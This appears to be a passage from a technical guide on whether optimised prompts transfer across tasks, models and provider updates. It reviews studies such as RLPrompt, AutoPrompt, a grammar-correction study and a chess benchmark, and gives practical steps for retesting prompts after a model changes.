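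Some parts of a prompt transfer better than others. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), a model moves around a simulated world and carries out tasks such as opening a door or placing one object next to another. Prompts optimised on the more complicated tasks helped most on other tasks, because they contained advice on recovering from wrong turns and carrying out several steps in order, which every task needs. A prompt optimised on opening doors contained rules about keys and helped little with other tasks.

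### From chess puzzles to play

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tested whether prompts optimised on puzzles help a model play. Three models whose puzzle scores had improved significantly each played Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from ten starting positions. Each game stopped after the model had made ten moves, or earlier if it made an illegal move or the game ended, so the test covers openings, not whole games.

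Regret measures the quality of a move. It is the difference between Stockfish's evaluations of the best move and the move played, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). Each table entry gives the result before and after optimisation.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 26.3 → 33.9 | 14.5 → 16.3 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| Average regret | 56 → 53 | 4,608 → 4,517 | 7,094 → 7,030 |
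| Median regret | 8 → 8 | 47 → 33 | 71 → 48 |
| Games lost by checkmate, out of 30 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 6 | 14 → 9 |

Average regret fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the prompts don't help, because a few moves that allowed checkmate probably account for most of the average and would hide a modest improvement elsewhere. The average is 4,600 centipawns, which is more than all the pieces on one side are worth. Median regret and losses by checkmate fell for both DeepSeek and Qwen. Their combined losses by checkmate fell from 23 to 15 in 60 games, but the difference could be chance.

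The effect is also likely to be weak because an ordinary opening position often has nothing to win, and the model mainly has to avoid mistakes. Every puzzle has a winning move, so advice to look first at checks and captures is more useful there. Anyone who optimises a prompt on a simplified version of a task should expect a similar gap and test the prompt on the task itself.

### Which edits help which tasks

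If some kinds of edit reliably helped some kinds of task, we could tell in advance which parts of a prompt to carry over. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) looks for such patterns in the logs of prompt searches. Its main analysis covers 2,095 revisions that MIPROv2 made on tasks involving commonsense, mathematics, logic, multi-step questions and what the paper calls sequential reasoning.

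For each revision, they recorded what changed and how much accuracy rose or fell. They had GPT-4o rate the prompts on features such as clarity and irrelevant detail, and they also searched the added text for stock phrases. They then compared revisions that contained a certain kind of edit with revisions that didn't, weighting them to make the starting prompts similar. Four links survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

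| Kind of edit | Task group | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant detail | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Adding "make sure to", "do not" and similar | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Adding "be concise", "avoid" and similar | Logic | −8.3 points |

The two sequential results come from a single dataset, which asks for the last letters of a list of words. This appears in Gong and Wen's appendix, although they write that all four links involve at least two datasets. The mathematics result comes mostly from MultiArith, where the difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. Models already got about 97% of the mathematics questions right, so an edit could lower accuracy much more than raise it. The logic result is the most consistent, at −9.9 and −7.1 points on its two datasets.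 It also makes sense, because a request for brevity may cut short the reasoning the model needs.

None of this shows that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" when a prompt is doing badly, and it often makes several edits at once. In the logs, phrases that ask for step-by-step reasoning went with slightly lower mathematics scores, although this link was not significant. But when Gong and Wen added a structured request of this kind to a prompt in their own experiment, a small Qwen model solved 60% of 25 GSM8K problems instead of 28%.

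Gong and Wen also used their results to predict how well optimisation would work on a type of task they had left out, but their predictions were worse than chance. The table is therefore useful for finding changes to try, such as removing a request for brevity from a reasoning prompt, but not for predicting which prompts will transfer.

### Before reusing a prompt

The most useful test compares three scores on 100 to 200 labelled examples of the new data: the old prompt's, that of a plain instruction someone has written for the new data, and the majority baseline. The old prompt's accuracy on its original data doesn't matter here.

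| Result on the new data | What to do |
|---|---|
| The old prompt clearly beats the plain instruction | Keep it |
| The two score about the same | Use the plain instruction, and search again if its accuracy is too low |
| The old prompt does worse | Drop it and search again |
| Neither beats the majority baseline | Check the labels and the answer format before searching |

Even a prompt that passes may score well below one found by a new search. The prompts transferred from Yelp to Flipkart scored a respectable 78.4%, but a search on Flipkart reached 85.1%. A short search gives a rough estimate of the gap, as long as its best prompt is compared with the old one on fresh examples.

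A different set of labels, form of answer, or task calls for a new search straight away. The old prompt can still be one of the starting points. If it is readable, it is worth checking for rules that only suit the old data, such as an instruction to reply with a number. If the new prompt has to work on both the old and the new data, the score set should contain both.

A prompt that stays in use on one data source needs to be retested on newly labelled examples from time to time. With accuracy near 85% and 200 examples in each sample, two samples can differ by about seven points by chance, so a smaller drop is not by itself a reason to search for a new prompt.

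## Using the prompt on another model

If a large model is expensive or its gradients are unavailable, someone may search for a prompt on a small open model and then use it on the large one. Others may need one prompt for several models. Anyone who builds on a commercial service will also have to move the prompt to a new model when the provider replaces the old one.

The source model is the model the search ran on, and the target model is the one that later uses the prompt. A target model's native prompt comes from a search on the target model itself.

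It is tempting to compare a prompt's accuracy on the target model with its accuracy on the source model. But a weaker target model would score lower with any prompt, so this comparison confuses the quality of the prompt with the quality of the model. The useful comparisons keep the target model fixed:

$$\text{gain} = A_T(z_S) - A_T(z_0) \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = A_T(z_T) - A_T(z_S)$$

$A_T$ is accuracy on the target model, $z_S$ is the prompt from the source model, $z_0$ is the seed prompt (or a hand-written one if the search had no seed), and $z_T$ is the native prompt. The gain shows whether the moved prompt is better than one that needed no search. The loss shows how much accuracy a new search on the target model would add.

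### RLPrompt's prompts on seven models

Deng and colleagues searched for two-token prompts for film reviews on three sizes of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2, then tried every prompt on every model. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with native prompts in bold.

| Source model | distilGPT-2 | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
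| distilGPT-2 | **72.2** | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 66.7 | **80.5** | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 80.9 | 86.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 72.9 | 73.4 | **82.1** | 85.5 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 90.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 65.5 | 69.6 | 82.5 | **88.1** | 69.0 | 81.0 | 87.8 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 65.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 | **78.5** | 79.5 | 77.2 |
| RoBERTa base | 67.7 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 71.3 | **88.2** | 89.9 |
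| RoBERTa large | 68.8 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 84.6 | **90.7** |

The table here has the source models in the rows, following the paper's axis labels, although the paper's caption puts them in the columns. Only the labels fit the statement in the paper's text that prompts from RoBERTa base do as well or better on RoBERTa large. Accuracy rises from 88.2% to 89.9% if the source is in the rows, but would fall to 84.6% if it were in the columns.

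Deng and colleagues report that prompts from larger models do much worse on smaller ones, and suggest that the structures these prompts activate are less developed in small models. Accuracy with RoBERTa large's prompts falls from 90.7% to 76.8% on DistilRoBERTa, but most of this drop comes from DistilRoBERTa being a weaker model. Prompts optimised on DistilRoBERTa itself reach only 78.5%, 1.7 points higher. The loss is larger for GPT-2, where the large model's prompts score 69.6% on the small one, 10.9 points below prompts optimised on the small model.

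Measured this way, the whole table supports a different conclusion from the paper's. Prompts lost 4.6 points on average when moved to a smaller model of the same family and 6.8 when moved to a larger one. Prompts from the smallest models did especially badly on the largest. DistilRoBERTa's prompts scored 13.5 points below the native ones on RoBERTa large, and distilGPT-2's scored 12.7 points below on GPT-2 large.

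The paper's most practical suggestion is to search on a cheap small model and use the prompt on an expensive large one. The results in the table support this when the two models are fairly close in size. RoBERTa base's prompts lost 0.8 points when used on RoBERTa large, and GPT-2 medium's lost 2.6 on GPT-2 large.

Prompts also transferred between masked and left-to-right models. RoBERTa base's prompts scored 87.8% on GPT-2 large, almost as high as GPT-2 large's own prompts. DistilRoBERTa's scored between 59% and 66% on the GPT-2 models, not far above the 50% or so from guessing. Across all 42 transfers, scores averaged 6.5 points lower than with the target model's own prompts. Only four transferred prompts scored higher, by 1.1 points at most.

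On RoBERTa large, the hand-written prompt scored 82.8%. Searched prompts from four of the six source models beat it, but those from the two smallest, DistilRoBERTa and distilGPT-2, did not.

### AutoPrompt's prompts on fifteen models

In a 2023 comparison of 15 models, Rakotonirina and colleagues tested AutoPrompt's prompts for factual questions on models other than the ones they were optimised for. Most did worse than prompts optimised for the model being tested, and the losses were larger between model families than between sizes of the same model. Prompts optimised for BERT base scored 47.0% on BERT large, close to the 49.5% for BERT large's own prompts. Prompts optimised for T5 large scored 20.8% on BERT base, compared with 50.1% for BERT base's own.

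The average loss also tended to be larger for prompts from larger source models, with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers have no clear explanation. The result casts some doubt on the idea that prompts from larger models are safer to share, but it is based on 15 source models, some of which had poor native prompts.

A mixed version of AutoPrompt uses two models in the search. A generator model proposes replacement tokens, and a different evaluator model tests them and chooses one. The chosen tokens therefore tend to work on more than one model. The evaluator needs only the probabilities of the answers, not gradients.

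The best pair was BERT base as generator and T5 large as evaluator. Its prompts averaged 29.5% over the 15 models, compared with 26.9% for prompts from BERT base alone. The table compares the two sets of prompts on some of the target models. The last row is the average over the 13 models not used in either search.

| Target model | Hand-written | From BERT base | From BERT base and T5 large | Native AutoPrompt |
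|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| DistilBERT | 6.8 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 44.1 |
| BART large | 27.1 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 26.6 |
| T5 small | 14.9 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 31.4 |
| T5 base | 24.4 | 29.3 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.5 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| Average of 13 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 30.7 |

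On models not used in the search, the mixed prompts scored about seven points higher than the hand-written ones and about three points lower than the native ones. Even the best shared prompts, though, barely beat this test's majority baseline of 26.9%. On BART large and the two largest GPT-2 models, the transferred prompts beat the native ones, because AutoPrompt's own search works badly on those models and produces weak prompts.

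BERT base, the generator, scored 41.1% with the mixed prompts, down from 50.1% with its native ones. T5 large improved from 42.0% to 44.5%, presumably because BERT proposed better tokens than T5 large could find alone.

Other pairings did not work. BERT base with GPT-2 medium as evaluator averaged 27.0%, hardly more than BERT base alone. T5 large with GPT-2 medium averaged 16.0%, below the 18.9% that each model averaged alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues then paired BERT base with each of the 15 models and found that a partner's native accuracy was a useful guide to how well the mixture's prompts transferred to other models. But the correlations were only 0.22 with BERT as generator and 0.49 with BERT as evaluator, so choosing a partner still means trying several. BERT worked better as generator than as evaluator, and most partners were better evaluators than BERT.

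The mixed prompts also did better on a harder version of the test, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name, such as a person's nationality. They averaged 21.7%, compared with 19.9% for BERT base's prompts.

#### What the better-travelling prompts had in common

The researchers tested four guesses about the prompts that travel well:

| Property | BERT base | BERT base and T5 large |
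|---|---|---|
| Tokens that form real English words | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| Share of accuracy left after shuffling the tokens | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| Effect of deleting the last token | Very large drop | Smaller drop |
| Similarity in meaning to the hand-written prompt (t-score) | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Prompts made of real words might transfer better because models split text into tokens differently. One of BERT's prompts for the location of an organisation contains "slalomgraphers", made of pieces that another model may divide in other places. A prompt that depends on one token order or one final token might also be exploiting a quirk of the source model. The results agree with these three guesses. However, the prompts that transferred better were less similar in meaning to the hand-written ones, which contradicts a fourth guess that similarity would help.

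These are only correlations, and the evidence for some of them is weak. For example, the difference in shuffled accuracy is smaller than the variation between shuffles. The prompts from BERT base and GPT-2 medium had the highest share of real words, 88.6%, but transferred hardly better than BERT's own. T5 large's prompts were the least sensitive to shuffling but did poorly on other models. The mixed prompts may have inherited this low sensitivity from T5 large, and it may have nothing to do with why they transfer. Removing non-words from a prompt is therefore reasonable to try, but the edited prompt still needs to be tested on the target model.

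### Rewritten instructions on other models

Readable instructions should transfer to another model better than trigger tokens, because any model that follows instructions can use them. But an instruction optimiser corrects the mistakes of one model, and the next model may make different ones.

#### Grammar correction

The clearest example of this comes from Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. The task is to correct learners' English while changing as little as possible. Language models tend to do too much, rewriting sentences that were already correct. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's corrections that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the errors that it corrected, and gives precision more weight:

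$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The researchers started from one detailed prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 revise it separately for four models, with human guidance. They then tried each version on all four models.

| Prompt tuned for | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | **52.3** | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
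| GPT-4.1 mini | 42.2 | **57.4** | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | **59.5** | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | **59.0** |

Each model scores highest with the prompt optimised for it. Among the three commercial models, five of the six prompts moved from one model to another still beat the seed prompt. All three prompts moved from a commercial model to Qwen3-8B lowered its score, and the one from Gemini cut it by more than half.

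With the seed prompt, Gemini corrected 53.1% of the errors (recall), but only 55.8% of its corrections were right (precision). Its tuned prompt listed what to leave alone, which raised precision to 65.5% and lowered recall to 42.4%. Qwen, by contrast, already corrected too few errors with the seed prompt, at 30.2%. Gemini's tuned prompt told it to hold back further, and its recall fell to 6.8% while its precision hardly changed, at about 61%.

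The comparison isn't quite fair to Gemini's prompt, because Qwen received 15 sentences per request with the prompts from Gemini, GPT and Claude, but only five with the seed prompt and its own tuned prompt. Larger batches make models correct less. In a separate test, the share of sentences that Qwen left untouched rose from 43.8% with one sentence per request to 80.7% with 120. Batch size can't fully explain the low score of Gemini's prompt, though, because the prompts from GPT and Claude also ran with 15 sentences and scored around 20 points higher.

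The native prompts have an unfair advantage of their own. Karpo and Chernodub tried about a hundred versions per model, in single runs, and chose the best by its score on the same sentences that the table uses. Where a native prompt leads by only a point or so, part of that lead is therefore luck. The collapse on Qwen is far too large for luck to explain.

They also moved prompts from the model they tuned on to a larger model in the same family. The results were mixed on CoNLL-2014, a set of essays they had not tuned on. GPT-4.1 mini's prompt raised GPT-5.4 from 64.0 to 65.5, Claude Sonnet's left Claude Opus 4.6 almost unchanged (66.0 to 65.8), and Gemini 3 Flash's raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 62.6 to 67.1. On the test set of the main benchmark, BEA-2019, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.9 to 78.3, within half a point of the best single fine-tuned model. Nobody had tuned a prompt directly on the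 larger models, so it is unknown how much more that would have improved their scores. But Gemini 3 Flash's prompt, which ruined Qwen's results, worked very well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that models in the same family have similar weaknesses.

#### Chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tested the best prompt found for each of seven models on the other six and on an eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Compared with the seed prompt, the transferred prompt raised the target model's accuracy in 31 of the 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two.

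A prompt's gain on the model it was optimised for did not predict how much it helped other models. The prompt with the largest such gain, optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The best prompts for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the test, raised its accuracy by only about two points, but Jev's prompt improved all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%.

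The contents of the prompts may explain some of this. Flash Lite's best optimiser wrote prompts that were about 78% solved examples, chosen because they helped Flash Lite. Jev is an unusual service that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, so an optimiser working on it has only chess mistakes to fix, not formatting errors. The optimiser's advice may therefore be more about chess and less about the model. This is a guess, and one model is too few to test it.

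The count of 31 out of 49 looks better than it should for two reasons. The seed prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, so any added advice had plenty of room to help. The researchers also chose each source prompt by its score on the 559 test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. Advice that happens to suit those puzzles could help several models without helping on new ones.

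Some of the significance marks should be read with caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in every repeated run, so the paper counts even the smallest change in its score as significant.

#### Questions about what follows from a text

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found less benefit. As part of a study of whether researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one, they ran GEPA separately on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was ANLI, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a text. They then gave each model the other ten models' prompts and measured how its performance changed from its seed prompt on 400 questions.

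Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. The result also depended on the direction in which a prompt was moved between two models, so knowing that the models are similar doesn't settle which should be the source.

The target models gave the same answer as with their seed prompt on 90.4% of the questions, so a prompt moved from another model changed about 38 of the 400 answers. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the net effect would typically be up to about 1.5 points in either direction. The average change of −1.4 points could come from many small, mostly random changes with a slight tendency to hurt. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights, which kept only 54% of its answers when given the prompt tuned for Llama 4 Maverick.

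In a further test, the researchers took ten varied prompts from a GEPA run on GPT-4.1 and tried them on all eleven models. For each question, they measured how far each new prompt shifted a model's answer towards one label or another. The shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variation in the shifts in another. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave very similar answers under any given prompt, responded quite differently when the prompt changed. This makes transfer hard to predict, and similar answers from two models are a poor reason to expect a prompt to carry over from one to the other.

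Chlenski and colleagues also propose a measure of how easily a prompt pulls one model towards another. Across questions, it correlates the gap between the source and the target under their seed prompts with how far the target moves when given the source's prompt. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.71, which they read as strong convergence towards the source models, and Llama 3 8B scored −0.09. However, both quantities subtract the target's original score, which by itself pushes the correlation upwards and may partly explain the high values. A prompt that merely made the target less confident about everything would appear to pull it towards any source.

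#### Shorter prompts, and the layout of the input

GRACE (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *No Loss, No Gain*) removes overly specific rules during the search, as TextReg does. It gives the optimiser model three successes along with three failures, so that the model doesn't overcorrect for the failures. After five rejected revisions in a row, the optimiser model shortens the prompt and replaces rules about specific cases with more general ones.

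When prompts found on DeepSeek-V3 were used on other models, GRACE's prompts reportedly transferred better than those of rival methods. This is a reason to prefer GRACE's prompts for use on another model, but it doesn't show that reusing a prompt works better than searching again on the target model.

A search can fit a prompt's layout to a model as well as its wording. Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, optimised prompts for separating the overlapping conversations in a group chat. They let GEPA change either the instructions or the layout, which is how a program turns the chat log into text. With Qwen3.5-9B, changing only the layout beat the seed prompt in all four versions of the task, while changing only the instructions didn't always help. Two of the same researchers had earlier found by hand that the best layout differs between models. A prompt that does badly on a new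 model may therefore need a new layout more than new instructions.

### Soft prompts on another model

Soft prompts are much harder to move to another model. A soft prompt made of 768-number vectors doesn't fit a model whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Even when the sizes match, the vectors usually have a different meaning in the new model.

A variation on the toy example from the AutoPrompt section shows why. In that example, the best vector was (1, −0.5), and the best token, "totally", had the embedding (1, 0). A second model could work identically but store the two numbers of every embedding in the opposite order. Its best vector would be (−0.5, 1), and its embedding for "totally" would be (0, 1). On this model, the old vector, (1, −0.5), would give the right answer a probability of about 1%, but the word "totally" would still give it 78%, because each model looks up its own embedding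 for the word.

Real models differ in far more than the order of the numbers in their embeddings. Rakotonirina and colleagues moved OptiPrompt's vectors between seven models with embeddings of 768 numbers. The models got between 40% and 48% of the facts right with vectors trained for them, but almost all of the vectors moved from another model scored below 5%.

The exceptions were pairs in which one model is a distilled version of the other, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it. The distilled model probably began with the same embeddings as the larger one.

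| Moved from | Moved to | Accuracy | Native accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | DistilRoBERTa | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa base | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| DistilBERT | BERT base | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| BERT base | DistilBERT | 11.9 | 46.4 |

Shared embeddings therefore help a lot but don't guarantee transfer, as the last row shows. By the same reasoning, vectors probably have some chance of still working after an update if the developer made the new version by training the old one further, and almost none if the developer trained it from scratch.

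There are two ways to move tuned vectors to another model. One is to round the vectors to tokens, which loses nearly all of their accuracy, as OptiPrompt's vectors for BERT showed. The other, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to learn a projection that converts vectors from the source model's embedding space into the target's. This requires access to both models' embeddings, so it doesn't work with a service that accepts only text. Even with that access, retuning the vectors on the target model takes only forward and backward passes, so the old vectors are often more useful as a starting point than as a finished prompt.

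### When the provider updates the model

Updating a model also transfers the prompt to a different model, though the user didn't choose this and may not be told. In one experiment, Chlenski and colleagues measured how much removing a sentence from the input changed a model's confidence in its answer. They repeated the experiment five times on every model and compared the results with their own run from about two months earlier. The table gives the correlation between runs, where 1 means that the results matched perfectly.

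| Model | Between repeated runs | With the run two months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models on the researchers' own hardware | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, through an API | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.891 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.925 |

Gemini's repeated runs matched each other perfectly but not the earlier run. Random variation can't explain that, so something about the service had probably changed in between. The change was modest, and the experiment measured sensitivity to single sentences rather than accuracy. But even a small change could make a prompt less effective if it was tuned to a model's particular faults.

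The safest approach is to keep using the same model for as long as possible. An open-weight model stays the same if the user keeps the file and runs it in the same way. Some providers offer dated versions, and requesting one of these is safer than using a general name that may later point to a new model. Karpo and Chernodub could request dated versions of OpenAI's models, but Anthropic and Google did not expose exact version identifiers for the models used in the study.

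Providers eventually retire old versions, so it also pays to prepare for a change:

1. Save the seed prompt, the search settings and the labelled examples along with the final prompt. Without them, one can neither measure the gain on a new model nor repeat the search.
2. Keep about 200 labelled examples that no search has used, with the current model's answer to each. Run the prompt on them regularly, say once a month, to catch unannounced changes.
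3. When a new version arrives, run the old prompt, the seed prompt and a fresh plain instruction on it, using the same examples. Repeat the runs if the answers vary.
4. Run a short search on the new model from both the old prompt and the seed prompt, and compare the winner with the old prompt on examples that the search didn't use.
5. Check the surroundings too: the label words, the layout of the input, the answer format and the number of inputs per request.

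The third step may show that the plain instruction is now good enough. A prompt full of corrections for faults the new model doesn't have can make its results worse, as Gemini's prompt did on Qwen.

The answers saved in the second step allow McNemar's test to be applied to a small change. If an update changes the verdict on 20 of the 200 examples, 13 from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, accuracy drops by three points, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. This is too weak to justify a new search by itself, and labelling more examples would be a better first step. If 18 verdicts change from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, accuracy drops by eight points and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

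Someone who expects frequent model changes can score candidate prompts on two models from different families during the search and keep those that do well on both. The mixed version of AutoPrompt uses this idea, and an instruction optimiser could do the same. The chosen prompt will probably score a little lower on the current model than its native prompt would. As in the failed pairings, a badly chosen second model can also make the prompt worse on most other models.
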